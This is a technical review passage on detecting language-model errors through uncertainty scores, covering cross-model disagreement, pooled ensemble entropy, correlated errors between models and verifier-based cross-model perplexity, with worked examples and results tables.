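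Many small models are distilled by training them to match a larger model's output probabilities, which do not preserve the larger model's logit level. Ma and colleagues state that LogTokU cannot estimate the uncertainty of such models. Cui and colleagues nonetheless apply a similar Dirichlet construction to a proxy model that reproduces the responses of a model with hidden logits. Any evidence in the proxy's logits is the proxy's own, and the hidden model's logit level remains unknown.

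Comparing ranks is safer than comparing values. *Calibrating Uncertainty for Zero-Shot Adversarial CLIP* (2025), which studies a model that matches images with text, argues that rescaling the logits by a temperature changes the size of the uncertainty values but not their order. One could therefore convert each model's scores to percentiles over a shared set of questions, or use labelled answers to convert them to error rates. Neither conversion corrects for shifts that vary between positions, so one would still have to test whether each model's ranking detects errors.

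### Can these scores replace a second model?

The evidence does not support replacing a second model with any of these scores, because none of the experiments compares them with another model's answers to the same questions. Semantic Energy comes closest with its test on unanimous answers, but the signal there was weak and may have come partly from ordinary log-probabilities.

These estimates probably also miss many confident errors. Even if high logits did show that a model had seen many similar cases, those cases could all have contained the same falsehood. A popular misconception would then have strong evidence and a low EU. Weight noise has a similar limit, because the altered versions all start from the same trained weights. If the model has firmly learned a wrong answer, small changes will probably leave that answer in place.

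Some of these checks also require information that users of closed models can't get. An API that returns log-probabilities does not show the overall level of the logits, and TokUR needs the model's weights. Asking another model may be the only one of these checks available to such users.

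## What does disagreement between models' answers measure?

Cross-model disagreement measures how far one model's answers differ in meaning from those of comparable models. Hamidieh and colleagues call it epistemic uncertainty because they assume that the other models, taken together, approximate the true distribution of answers. That assumption fails when the other models make the same mistake as the first, and the score is then low even though the answer is wrong. The score is therefore less useful when models often make the same errors.

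### Computing the score

The method samples $n$ answers from the reference model and $n$ from each of $m$ auxiliary models. A separate network, sentence-T5-xl, converts each answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. The similarity $s$ of two answers is the cosine of the angle between their embeddings, which is 1 if the embeddings point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles.

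Self-similarity is the average similarity among the reference model's own answers $r_1, \ldots, r_n$. Cross-similarity is the average similarity between those answers and the answers $r_j^{(i)}$ of each auxiliary model $i$:

$$S_{\text{self}} = \frac{1}{n^2}\sum_{k=1}^{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} s(r_k, r_j), \qquad S_{\text{cross}} = \frac{1}{m n^2}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\sum_{k=1}^{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} s(r_k, r_j^{(i)})$$

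The self-consistency score is $1 - S_{\text{self}}$, and the epistemic score is the gap $S_{\text{self}} - S_{\text{cross}}$. Hamidieh and colleagues add the two to get total uncertainty, which equals $1 - S_{\text{cross}}$ because $S_{\text{self}}$ cancels.

Suppose a model always answers "J.K. Rowling" when asked who published *Harry Potter*. Of four auxiliary models, three always answer "Scholastic" and one always answers "J.K. Rowling". If identical answers have a similarity of 1 and different ones 0, self-similarity is 1 and cross-similarity is 0.25. The self-consistency score is 0, so it doesn't flag the wrong answer, but the epistemic score is 0.75.

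The self-similarity formula also compares each answer with itself. With two answers per model, two of the four comparisons are therefore perfect matches, so on average the formula measures only half of the model's real variation, and the other half is counted in the epistemic score. With ten answers, only a tenth is miscounted this way. Hamidieh and colleagues used two answers per model for their main epistemic results, so if they applied the formula as published, those results partly reflect ordinary self-consistency. The total score is unaffected as long as the reference model is not one of its own auxiliaries.

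### A gap of zero does not mean that the models match

The derivation starts from an ideal model whose answers follow the true distribution. Epistemic uncertainty is the gap between the reference model and this ideal model. Since nobody has the ideal model, Hamidieh and colleagues replace it with an average over real models.

They interpret the gap using kernels, which are similarity functions that work like inner products between vectors. Each model then has a mean vector, the average over its possible answers. If $\mu$ is the mean vector of the reference model and $\mu^*$ that of the ideal, the gap is

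$$D = \lVert\mu\rVert^2 - \langle\mu, \mu^*\rangle$$

The squared maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), a standard distance between two distributions, is $\lVert\mu\rVert^2 + \lVert\mu^*\rVert^2 - 2\langle\mu, \mu^*\rangle$. It includes both models' self-similarity and is 0 only when the mean vectors are equal. The gap includes only the reference model's, so Hamidieh and colleagues call it one-sided, but they state that it is also 0 only when the mean vectors are equal.

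That statement is wrong in general, as a case with two unrelated answers, A and B, shows:

| Reference model | Comparison model | Self-similarity | Cross-similarity | Gap | Squared MMD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always A | Always B | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Always A | A or B equally often | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| A or B equally often | Always A | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| A 60% of the time, otherwise B | Always A | 0.52 | 0.60 | −0.08 | 0.32 |

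The gap is zero in the third row, even though the models behave quite differently, and negative in the fourth. If the reference model gives A with probability $p$ and the comparison model with probability $q$, the gap is $(p-q)(2p-1)$, which is zero whenever $p = 1/2$, regardless of $q$.

The missing condition, given in a lemma in the same paper, is that the two mean vectors have the same length, which means that both models are equally self-consistent. Even if the mean vectors are equal, the models may not give the same answers equally often, because cosine similarity between embeddings compares only averages.

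The lemma also shows that the gap cannot exceed the total variation distance between the two distributions, so a large gap is evidence of a real difference. Hamidieh and colleagues conclude that the gap is small only when the distributions align, but this does not follow. The third row is a counterexample, with a total variation distance of 0.5.

This flaw matters little for confident errors, where $p$ is close to 1 and the gap is almost $1-q$. Experiments by Hamidieh and colleagues fit the formula. With all their datasets combined, wrong answers had clearly higher epistemic scores than right ones among the 5% of answers with the most self-consistent samples. The difference shrank as self-consistency fell.

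Other measures treat all the models alike. *CUSP* (2026) groups answers by meaning and computes the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the models' answer distributions, which equals the mutual information of an ensemble. The divergence is zero only if all the models agree on the probability of each meaning. For the third row, it is 0.22 nats.

### How well it detects errors

Hamidieh and colleagues tested five instruction-tuned models with 7 to 9 billion parameters: Gemma 2, Granite 3.0, Llama 3.1, Mistral and Qwen 2.5. Each served in turn as the reference model. They used 100 prompts from each of ten tasks: seven question-answering datasets, school mathematics, translation from German and news summarization. To make the comparison fair, they computed total uncertainty from two answers from each of five models, and self-consistency from ten answers from one model. A 70-billion-parameter Llama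 model judged whether the reference model's first answer was right. In a check of 100 of these judgments, people disagreed with fewer than 6%.

The table shows the average AUROC over the five reference models.

| Task | Accuracy | Self-consistency | Epistemic score alone | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoQA (conversation about a text) | 95% | 0.66 | 0.77 | 0.80 |
| WMT16 (translation) | 94% | 0.74 | 0.70 | 0.87 |
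| TruthfulQA (misconceptions) | 74% | 0.53 | 0.54 | 0.56 |
| HotpotQA (several facts per question) | 63% | 0.58 | 0.65 | 0.73 |
| TriviaQA (trivia) | 58% | 0.77 | 0.60 | 0.82 |
| GSM8K (mathematics) | 53% | 0.62 | 0.53 | 0.65 |
| AmbigQA (partly ambiguous questions) | 52% | 0.72 | 0.52 | 0.75 |
| NQ-open (search queries) | 50% | 0.68 | 0.53 | 0.73 |
| QASPER (scientific papers) | 37% | 0.61 | 0.53 | 0.64 |
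| XSum (summaries) | 23% | 0.60 | 0.53 | 0.71 |

Total uncertainty beats self-consistency on every task, by 0.07 on average. When Hamidieh and colleagues pooled all models and tasks into one ranking, the lead was smaller (0.746 to 0.707). The translation figures above come from the results for individual models and contradict a separate table in the paper, which gives translation averages of 0.32 and 0.38.

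Two of the three largest gains are based on very few errors. With 100 prompts per task, each model made only three to nine mistakes on CoQA and translation. The AUROC for Mistral on CoQA rose from 0.458 to 0.819, but Mistral gave only five wrong answers, and with so few, an AUROC of 0.8 has a standard error of about 0.12. The gain on HotpotQA is better supported because each model made 29 to 42 mistakes.

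Only Mistral-7B has a published comparison with token-level scores. Its averages over eight tasks, without translation and summaries, were:

| Score | Average AUROC |
|---|---|
| Total uncertainty | 0.718 |
| Closeness centrality, a graph-based measure of the model's own samples | 0.639 |
| Self-consistency | 0.617 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.584 |
| Mean token entropy | 0.571 |
| Perplexity | 0.562 |

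The token-level scores varied widely by task. On TriviaQA, mean token entropy scored 0.696 and perplexity 0.672, but both fell below 0.5 on mathematics and on questions about scientific papers. Total uncertainty scored highest on only four of the eight tasks, and on mathematics it scored 0.61, compared with 0.77 for SelfCheckGPT. Its average also depends on those five CoQA errors. Without CoQA, its lead over self-consistency narrows from 0.10 to 0.06, though its lead over mean token entropy is still 0.12.

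Adding the epistemic score made the ranking worse in eight of the 50 combinations of model and task, and five of those involved Llama. Llama's AUROC fell from 0.727 to 0.626 on mathematics and from 0.808 to 0.713 on NQ-open. The epistemic score alone had an AUROC below 0.5 in 11 combinations, including 0.346 for Llama on mathematics. Llama was the most accurate of the five models on mathematics, at 69%, while Mistral's accuracy was 35%, so weaker models often contradicted Llama's correct answers. Qwen had the same problem with summaries, where the judge accepted 48% of its outputs and no more than 20% of any other model's. Llama was only average on NQ-open, so being stronger than the other models does not explain its loss there.

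The benefit looks smaller when measured by the accuracy of the answers a user sees. If the system answers only the 80% of questions with the lowest uncertainty, using total uncertainty instead of self-consistency raises accuracy from 66.2% to 69.2% on HotpotQA and from 69.0% to 70.2% on TriviaQA. On TruthfulQA, it lowers accuracy from 75.0% to 73.0%.

The method also helped with larger commercial models. On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, it raised the AUROC from 0.59 to 0.70 for GPT-4o and from 0.53 to 0.58 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, though the latter is still close to the 0.5 expected from guessing.

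### Why unique answers help

Hamidieh and colleagues found that disagreement was more useful on datasets where models tended to answer the same questions correctly than on datasets where they had different strengths. For each dataset, they measured redundancy, the overlap between the sets of questions that different models answer correctly, and complementarity, how much accuracy would exceed the best model's if someone could always pick a model that was right. The AUROC of the epistemic score had a correlation of 0.72 with redundancy and −0.72 with complementarity.

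The score works when models agree on right answers and disagree when they are wrong. A translation or a fact from a given text usually has one correct meaning, so models that get it right will agree. If the models' knowledge differs, auxiliary models that answer wrongly will disagree with a correct answer. Two good summaries can also differ in meaning because they emphasise different points. This inflates the score, as does ambiguity in questions with several right answers.

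The correlations come from about ten datasets, and the datasets with the highest redundancy also have the fewest errors. The correlations support the explanation, but there are too few datasets to show how the score would behave on a new task.

### Choosing the auxiliary models

Hamidieh and colleagues set three conditions for the auxiliary models:

- They should cover a range of plausible answers, including the true one.
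- They should differ in more than small perturbations, because near-copies of the reference model would repeat its mistakes.
- Each model's weight should reflect its credibility, so equal weights suit only models of similar accuracy.

They tried to meet all three by taking models of similar size from different developers and weighting them equally. In the mathematics and summary results, models of the same size differed in accuracy by a factor of two or more, so equal weights gave the weaker ones too much influence.

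The other two conditions have some experimental support. When the auxiliaries were copies of the reference model with noise added to their weights, the gains were smaller and less consistent than with models from other developers. With Mistral as the reference, even one auxiliary model improved on self-consistency. More auxiliaries helped further, and the biggest improvement usually came from going from one to two.

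Auxiliary models do not have to be as capable as the reference model to help. On TriviaQA, a model less than half Mistral's size improved Mistral's AUROC, although larger ones helped more. Models of 7 to 9 billion parameters also improved error detection for the 32-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5. One answer from each of five models gave an average AUROC of 0.89, compared with 0.77 for 20 answers from a single model. These two averages come from a separate experiment in which total uncertainty scored higher than in the main one, so they are best compared only with each other.

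The choice of similarity measure seems to matter more for comparisons between models than within one. Hamidieh and colleagues repeated the TriviaQA test with a language-inference model instead of embeddings. Average AUROC rose from 0.82 to 0.86 for total uncertainty but stayed at 0.77 for self-consistency. A likely reason is that contradictory answers such as "The publisher was Scholastic" and "The publisher was Bloomsbury" have similar embeddings.

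### Pooling the answers of several models

A system can judge the answer that several models choose together, instead of judging one model against others. In *Teaming LLMs to Detect and Mitigate Hallucinations*, Till, Smeaton and colleagues (2025) split a budget of 40 samples equally among the models and group all the answers by meaning. The final answer comes from the largest group. Their uncertainty score, consortium entropy, is the semantic entropy of the pooled samples.

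The publisher example shows how this differs from Hamidieh and colleagues' method. Three of the five models answer "Scholastic" and two answer "J.K. Rowling", so the group returns "Scholastic" with an entropy of 0.67 nats, close to the maximum of 0.69 for two answers. Pooling corrects the error but assigns high uncertainty to the right answer. If three models had answered "J.K. Rowling", the group would have returned that mistake with the same entropy.

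Pooled entropy, like the total entropy of any ensemble, is the sum of the models' average semantic entropy and the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the models. *CoE* (2026) reports the two parts separately and calls the average entropy aleatoric, a label that has the same problems here as it does for a single model. Consortium entropy adds the two parts together, so it cannot show whether the models contradict one another or each model's own answers are inconsistent.

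Till and colleagues tested groups drawn from 15 models with 6 to 141 billion parameters on 11 tasks, all multiple-choice or mathematical so that software could match the answers. They compared each group with its members, giving each member all 40 samples. For 586 groups of strong, evenly matched models, the AUROC was on average 1.8% higher than the best member's and 5.6% higher than the median member's. These are relative changes, so an AUROC of 0.80 would rise to about 0.81 in the first case and 0.85 in the second. The comparison is slightly uneven because the group and the single model choose different answers and so have different errors to detect.

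Till and colleagues found that 68% of groups beat their best member's AUROC when the models only had to be similar in ability, compared with 92% when they also had to be strong. Weak models disagreed with correct answers more often, which raised the entropy of those answers. Till and colleagues also point out that several models that make the same mistake can outvote one expert model.

### Do different models make different mistakes?

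Both designs assume that models rarely give the same wrong answer. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, using multiple-choice results for more than 350 models from two public leaderboards. On the HELM leaderboard, when two models were both wrong, they picked the same option 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected if they chose among the wrong options at random.

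On HELM, sharing a developer was associated with an increase of about 2 percentage points in agreement between two models, while a rise of one standard deviation in one model's accuracy was associated with an increase of more than 5. Models from different developers may not be independent either. A Google model and one from Writer gave the same answer to 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues found no public statement of a connection between them.

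Newer models show the same pattern. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) reports that GPT-4.1 and three Claude models chose the same wrong option more often than expected on 46 questions from GPQA, a graduate-level science test, even after allowing for each model's preference for particular option letters. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) gives an even higher figure for this kind of agreement among 15 models on legal questions.

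| Models and task | Same option when wrong | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|
| 71 models, HELM | 60% | 33% |
| 349 models, Hugging Face leaderboard | 42% | 13% |
| GPT-4.1 and Claude Haiku 4.5, GPQA | 10 of 15 | 31% |
| GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPQA | 10 of 14 | 38% |
| GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4.7, GPQA | 6 of 12 | 27% |
| 15 models, Colombian law | 87% | Not given |

Ding's samples are small, so the result for Opus could be chance. Some of the shared errors may also be mistakes in the answer key. All four models missed the same six of the 46 questions, including one where they all chose D and the key lists B.

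These rates probably overstate the problem for free-form answers. A multiple-choice question has only a few wrong options, one of which its author may have written to be tempting, whereas free text allows many more wrong answers. *When LLMs Invent Rust Crates* (2026) examined Rust code that referred to things that do not exist. It found that 55% of the invented modules came from more than one model, compared with only 25% of the other inventions. How often models share errors therefore depends on the kind of error, even within one task.

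### Being wrong together is not the same as agreeing

Many studies measure whether models fail on the same questions. For detecting errors, what matters is whether they give the same wrong answer, because models that are wrong in different ways still disagree. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven developers whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.39. By a standard formula from survey statistics, nine such models carry as much information as

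$$\frac{9}{1 + 8 \times 0.39} \approx 2.2$$

independent ones. A majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, hardly better than the best single model at 71.8%.

Agreement was still informative. All nine models gave the same label on 319 of the 1,000 items, and that label was right on 290 of them (90.9%). All nine were wrong on 51 items. Disagreement could reveal 22 of these shared failures, where the models split between the only two wrong labels available. On the other 29, they all gave the same wrong label.

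*When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) covers 67 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. On MATH500, every model failed on 17 of 330 competition problems, or 5.2%. A statistical model fitted to the correlations between pairs of models predicted only 2.3%, so pairwise figures can understate how often a large group fails together. When the models had to answer GPQA questions without options to choose from, they all failed on 12.7%. No vote could have produced a right answer on those questions, but an uncertainty score could still have flagged them if the models gave different wrong answers. Chen's failure rates don't measure how often that happened.

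In *HalluScore* (2026), two Qwen models had a 69.8% overlap in the questions they hallucinated on, while GPT-5's overlap with most models was often below 35%. Part of that difference arises because GPT-5 hallucinated less often, which leaves fewer questions to overlap. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, far above the 0.1 to 0.3 typical of human forecasters. But when an unlikely event happens, all sensible forecasters are wrong in the same direction, so some of this correlation does not come from shared flaws.

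### Is a model from another developer enough?

Choosing models from different developers makes their errors less correlated, but the benefit can be small. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026) explain why in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*. Suppose two models judge claims as true or false, and accept false ones at rates $p_1$ and $p_2$. If their errors have correlation $\rho$, the share of false claims that both accept is

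$$\text{FA} = p_1 p_2 + \rho\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2)}$$

If two models each accept 20% of false claims and their errors have a correlation of 0.36, both accept 9.8% of them. Reducing the correlation to 0.26 lowers this shared error rate to 8.2%. Keeping the correlation at 0.36 but using models that each accept only 15% of false claims lowers the shared error rate to 6.8%. Accuracy can therefore matter more than diversity, and a more diverse auxiliary model that makes more errors may not help.

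Gorbett and colleagues tested 15 open models on five datasets. They compared pairs of models from the same family with pairs from different families, using probes, small classifiers that predict from a model's internal state whether a claim is true. With one kind of probe, pairing models from different families reduced the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but shared errors fell only from 9.8% to 8.9% of false claims. With another kind, shared errors rose from 8.4% to 8.9%. The test did not use free-form answers, where models have more room to differ.

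Contradictory claims can also reveal some shared errors without an answer key. If two models each accept both "61 is larger than 72" and "61 is smaller than 72", they must share an error. This check gives only a minimum count of shared errors, because it misses cases where both models accept the false claim and reject the true one. Someone choosing auxiliary models could use it to rule out pairs that often make the same contradictory judgements, but a pair that passes may still not be independent.

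### Newer models

The five open models in the main experiments by Hamidieh and colleagues date from 2024, as does GPT-4o. The newest models they tested, Gemma 3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, are from early 2025. The method could work better or worse on later models. Kim and colleagues found that more accurate models share more errors, which would make disagreement less useful. But Till and colleagues found that stronger models gained more from pooling. They suggest that strong models repeat their own mistakes more consistently, which makes self-consistency a weaker signal of error and leaves more errors that comparison with other models could catch.

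Ding's results for Claude Opus 4.7 show both effects. Opus gave the same answer in at least eight of ten samples on 88% of the GPQA questions, and 36% of those answers were wrong, so self-consistency missed many errors. An estimate from the published counts and accuracies suggests that GPT-4.1, as the only auxiliary, would have contradicted about two thirds of Opus's wrong answers and a little under half of its right ones. That corresponds to an AUROC of roughly 0.6, but the estimate uses fewer than 50 questions, and GPT-4.1 was less accurate than Opus.

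## What do a second model's token probabilities add?

Comparing sampled answers requires the auxiliary models to write their own answers and another method to judge which answers agree in meaning. A more direct option is to have a second model, the verifier, read the reference model's finished answer and assign a probability to each token. The resulting score is both token-level and cross-model, and it could flag a confident error because the verifier may give a low probability to text that the reference model wrote with near-certainty.

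### Cross-model perplexity and entropy

Gorbett and Jana (2026), in *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal*, define two scores of this kind. The reference model first answers a prompt $x$ by greedy decoding, which gives an answer $y$ of $L$ tokens. The verifier then processes the prompt and answer in one forward pass, a single run through the network that yields logits at every position. It generates no text. If $p_v$ is the verifier's distribution, cross-model perplexity (CMP) and cross-model entropy (CME) are

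$$\text{CMP} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{L}\sum_{j=1}^{L}\log p_v(y_j \mid x, y_{<j})\right)$$

$$\text{CME} = -\frac{1}{L}\sum_{j=1}^{L}\sum_{w} p_v(w \mid x, y_{<j})\,\log p_v(w \mid x, y_{<j})$$

where $w$ runs over the vocabulary. These are ordinary perplexity and mean token entropy, with the verifier's probabilities in place of the reference model's. In the paper's example, Llama-3-8B answers that the United States entered the Second World War in 1942. The right year is 1941, and Qwen2.5-7B gives "1942" a low probability, so CMP is high.

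The two scores differ most when the answer is a single token. Suppose the verifier assigns probabilities of 0.70, 0.20, 0.07 and 0.03 to options A, B, C and D of a multiple-choice question. If the reference model chose A, CMP is 1.4, and if it chose D, CMP is 33. CME is 0.86 nats in both cases because the verifier's distribution at the first position depends only on the question. For one-token answers, CME therefore measures how unsure the verifier is about the question, not whether it disagrees with the answer.

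### How well the two scores detect errors

Gorbett and Jana tested seven instruction-tuned models: Qwen2.5 (0.5 and 7 billion parameters), Llama 3 (1 and 8 billion), Gemma 3 (270 million), Mistral 7B and OLMo 3 7B. For each benchmark, they formed 14 or 15 pairs of models and used up to 2,000 questions. They used TriviaQA twice, with and without a supporting text.

| Average AUROC over all pairs | MMLU | TriviaQA, with text | TriviaQA, without text | GSM8K |
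|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model's own entropy | 0.595 | 0.732 | 0.779 | 0.584 |
| Reference model's own perplexity | 0.607 | 0.658 | 0.687 | 0.533 |
| CMP | 0.727 | 0.656 | 0.750 | 0.623 |
| CME | 0.625 | 0.743 | 0.738 | 0.621 |

On MMLU, CMP was the best of the four scores for 12 of 15 pairs. The gain was largest for models whose own entropy was almost useless. OLMo's entropy scored 0.503, while CMP scored 0.896 with Qwen-7B as the verifier. Mistral's entropy already scored 0.720, and CMP scored 0.753, 0.711 and 0.584 with its three verifiers.

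On trivia questions without a supporting text, the reference model's own entropy did slightly better than either cross-model score. This fits the idea that a model that hasn't learned the fact often spreads its probability over several guesses, so its own entropy is already high when it is likely to be wrong.

CMP's advantage on MMLU also holds for selective answering. Using CMP to choose which questions to answer gave an accuracy of 60.4%, averaged over all levels of coverage, compared with 53.1% using the model's own entropy. On GSM8K, the figures were 42.5% and 40.3%.

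The results for TriviaQA with a supporting text need more caution. Llama-3-8B answered 67% of the questions correctly without the text but only 43% with it, although the text should help. Gorbett and Jana cut answers off after eight tokens, so some answers counted as wrong may be badly formatted or unfinished rather than false.

### Reading a solution is not the same as solving the problem

A verifier can also answer the question itself, and any difference between its answer and the reference model's serves as the warning. Gorbett and Jana compared this method with CMP and CME on the pairs where the verifier's accuracy was more than 5 percentage points higher than the reference model's.

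| Average AUROC, accuracy gap above 5 points | MMLU | TriviaQA, with text | TriviaQA, without text | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CMP | 0.749 | 0.679 | 0.761 | 0.623 |
| CME | 0.628 | 0.759 | 0.737 | 0.621 |
| Verifier's own answer differs | 0.756 | 0.782 | 0.789 | 0.898 |
| Verifier's probability of "Yes, it is correct" | 0.518 | 0.510 | 0.526 | 0.603 |
| Semantic entropy of the reference model, ten samples | 0.611 | 0.747 | 0.804 | 0.728 |

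On MMLU, the verifier's own answer adds almost nothing to CMP. The forward pass used to compute CMP also gives the letter the verifier prefers, so both scores come from the same distribution.

On GSM8K, the verifier's own answer does far better, at 0.898 against 0.623. This is probably because the verifier's probabilities are conditional on everything the reference model has written so far. If a solution states that 3 × 4 = 14 and then adds 2, the verifier may give "14" a low probability but "16" a high one, since 16 follows from the mistake. Averaging over a long solution also dilutes the signal from a single wrong step, as it does with a model's own perplexity.

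Scoring only the final number does not reliably solve this problem. Across eight GSM8K pairs, it lowered the average AUROC of CMP from 0.663 to 0.618. The AUROC rose for two pairs, including from 0.748 to 0.854 when Qwen-7B scored OLMo's answers.

The verifier's accuracy explains part of the 0.898. Qwen-7B solved 90% of the problems, and its answers detected other models' errors with an AUROC of 0.916 to 0.985. A user with such an accurate verifier might simply use its answer. When the 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen model checked Gemma's answers, the AUROC was only 0.737.

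Asking the verifier whether the answer is correct worked poorly. The paper reports conflicting figures for this method on GSM8K, 0.603 in the main comparison and 0.463 in a separate test on eight of the same pairs.

### When the verifier gives a wrong answer a high probability

CMP fails if the verifier would make the same mistake. If both models have learned that "J.K. Rowling" is the answer to the publisher question, the verifier gives that name a high probability and CMP stays low. Gorbett and Jana offer this explanation for their worst result on TriviaQA with a supporting text. With Qwen-7B as the verifier for Mistral-7B's answers, CMP had an AUROC of 0.42, slightly worse than guessing, while Mistral's own entropy had an AUROC of 0.847. The two models were almost equally accurate, at 65% and 64%.

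Shared gaps may be only part of the explanation, because Mistral's own perplexity, which does not involve Qwen, scored 0.301 on these answers. The pattern was similar for OLMo, whose own perplexity scored 0.429. CMP scored 0.466 with Qwen-7B as OLMo's verifier, although Qwen was 13 points more accurate. CME stayed informative in both pairs, at 0.766 for Mistral and 0.843 for OLMo. Perplexity may therefore have responded to the form of these answers, such as punctuation or unusual phrasing.

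It is also odd that Mistral's own entropy and perplexity rank the answers in nearly opposite orders. Under greedy decoding, low entropy forces the chosen token to have high probability, which should make perplexity low too. A problem in how the experiment computed perplexity is another possible explanation.

Low perplexity does not guarantee correctness. *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (Veličković, Barbero and colleagues, 2026) proves this for a broad class of Transformers, the architecture behind most language models. If such a model predicts even one sequence accurately and confidently, there must be another sequence with very low perplexity that it predicts wrongly. The proof does not establish how often such sequences occur among real answers.

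Paraphrase causes the opposite error, a high score for a right answer. Suppose a verifier gives first-token probabilities of 0.60 to "Scholastic", 0.30 to "Rowling" and 0.02 to "It". The wrong answer "Rowling" gets a CMP of 3.3. If the reference model writes "It's Scholastic" and the verifier gives the last two tokens probabilities of 0.95 and 0.85, the right answer gets a higher CMP of 4.0. CME is less sensitive to paraphrase because it does not depend directly on the probability of "It".

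Something similar probably happened in the experiments. When Qwen-7B read Llama-3-8B's answers on TriviaQA, CMP averaged 46,000 where only Llama was wrong. But it averaged 97 where both models were right, which corresponds to a typical token probability of about 1%. A few extreme values can dominate such averages, but the average of 97 suggests that Qwen often gave a low probability to the wording of an answer whose content it could have produced.

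### Does the verifier need to be stronger?

In every pair that Gorbett and Jana tested, the verifier was at least as accurate as the reference model, so the results do not show how well a weaker verifier works. This limitation matters most to someone who already uses the strongest available model.

The size of the accuracy gap made little difference on MMLU, where its correlation with the AUROC of CMP was 0.12. On TriviaQA, the correlation was 0.63, which suggests that a verifier needs to have learned facts that the reference model lacks. On GSM8K, there was no significant trend.

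Gorbett and Jana conclude from MMLU that a second model of similar size from another family is enough, because different training leads to different errors. Their results do not show that the difference in family is what helps. They include only two same-family comparisons, but in both, the second model from the same family detected errors better than the one from the other family. On the small Qwen model's answers, CMP scored 0.841 with Qwen-7B and 0.749 with Llama-3-8B. On the small Llama model's answers, it scored 0.817 with Llama-3-8B and 0.786 with Qwen-7B, although Qwen-7B was more accurate.

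### Comparing models that split text differently

Models with different tokenisers can split the same text into different numbers of tokens, which distorts comparisons of per-token averages such as perplexity. Suppose two verifiers both give the answer "Scholastic" a probability of 0.25. In the first, the word is one token, so its perplexity is 4. In the second, it is two tokens with probabilities of 0.25 and 1, so its perplexity is 2. The answer therefore looks more plausible under the second verifier, although both give it the same probability.

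This does not invalidate the AUROC figures for CMP, because each one compares answers scored by a single verifier. It does matter when comparing CMP between verifiers or with the reference model's own perplexity. Even with one verifier, a name split into many tokens can get a lower perplexity than an equally improbable single-token name.

The total log-probability of the answer avoids this problem. In the example, both verifiers assign a cost of 2 bits, the negative base-2 logarithm of 0.25. To adjust for length, one can divide the total by the number of bytes $B$ in the text, which is the same for every model:

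$$\text{bits per byte} = \frac{-\log_2 p(y \mid x)}{B} = \frac{L}{B}\,\log_2 \text{PPL}$$

"Scholastic" is 10 bytes long, so both verifiers score 0.2 per byte. *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models* (2024) recommends averaging per byte or per word to compare models with different tokenisers.

The total for one token sequence is still not quite the probability of the text, because several token sequences can spell the same string and a model may divide its probability among them. *Ensembling Language Models with Sequential Monte Carlo* (2026) makes this point and therefore converts each model's distribution into one over bytes before comparing models. *Cross-Tokenizer Likelihood Scoring Algorithms for Language Model Distillation* (2025) gives algorithms for a related conversion. They compute the probability that one model's text, when retokenised with another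 model's tokeniser, begins with a given token sequence.

Using totals does not solve the problem for CME. Splitting a word into two tokens adds a position, often with almost no entropy, and the two models' positions may not line up.

Bits per byte still depends partly on the tokeniser. *Tokenizer Myths and Where To Find Them* (Schaeffer and Koyejo, 2026) shows this with untrained models that give every token in their vocabulary equal probability. These models have learned nothing, so a neutral measure would score them equally. But tokenisers make common words into single tokens, so the models give ordinary text a higher probability than other text of the same length. On English web text, a vocabulary of about 24,000 tokens scored best. The paper also proves that this can't be fully fixed. Any measure that gives its best expected score only to the true distribution, and gives equal scores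 to any two models that agree on the probability of every text, must score some untrained models better than others.

A more important problem for error detection is that the total includes more than the choice of answer. For a multiple-choice question, Schaeffer and Koyejo split the cost of the correct answer into three parts:

$$-\log p(y) = \underbrace{-\log P(F)}_{\text{format}}\; \underbrace{-\log P(c \mid F)}_{\text{decision}}\; \underbrace{-\log P(y \mid c, F)}_{\text{wording}}$$

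Here $F$ means that the response is one of the listed options, $c$ is the option it selects and $y$ is the exact text. Only the decision part concerns which option is right. In 49 trained models, the format part accounted for more of the difference between tokenisers than the decision part did, in all 16 combinations of test, model set and scoring method.

The same split applies to a verifier's score for an answer that may be wrong. On a multiple-choice test, dividing the verifier's probability for the chosen option by its total probability for all the options could isolate the decision part. This step is this report's suggestion and is not in Gorbett and Jana's formula. For free-form answers, the split cannot be exact because nobody can list every text that expresses a given answer.

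### Earlier methods that read another model's answer

*SelfCheckGPT* (2023) tested a second model's token probabilities as a baseline, although Gorbett and Jana write that they know of no earlier work that applies a verifier's logits to another model's answer. The baseline used LLaMA, an open model, to compute token probabilities for passages that GPT-3 had written. These detected false sentences noticeably less well than GPT-3's own probabilities. *SelfCheckGPT* attributes the difference to style, because LLaMA could give a passage a low probability simply for being unlike its own writing. Entropy worked better than probability for LLaMA, which fits the finding that CME is less sensitive to paraphrase than CMP.

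Creo, Cerezo-Costas and colleagues (2025), in *Ask a Local*, used several verifiers, each trained on a different language. They expected, for example, that a model trained on Spanish would give a false statement about a Spanish king a lower probability than the other models would. The method measures how much the perplexity of the most relevant models differs from that of the rest, and adds the average perplexity of all the models.

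To align the tokenisers, Creo and colleagues assigned each word the highest perplexity among its tokens. An average would have favoured models that split words into more pieces, because the later pieces are easy to predict. They then rescaled each model's values using the words of the question, which should contain no hallucinations.

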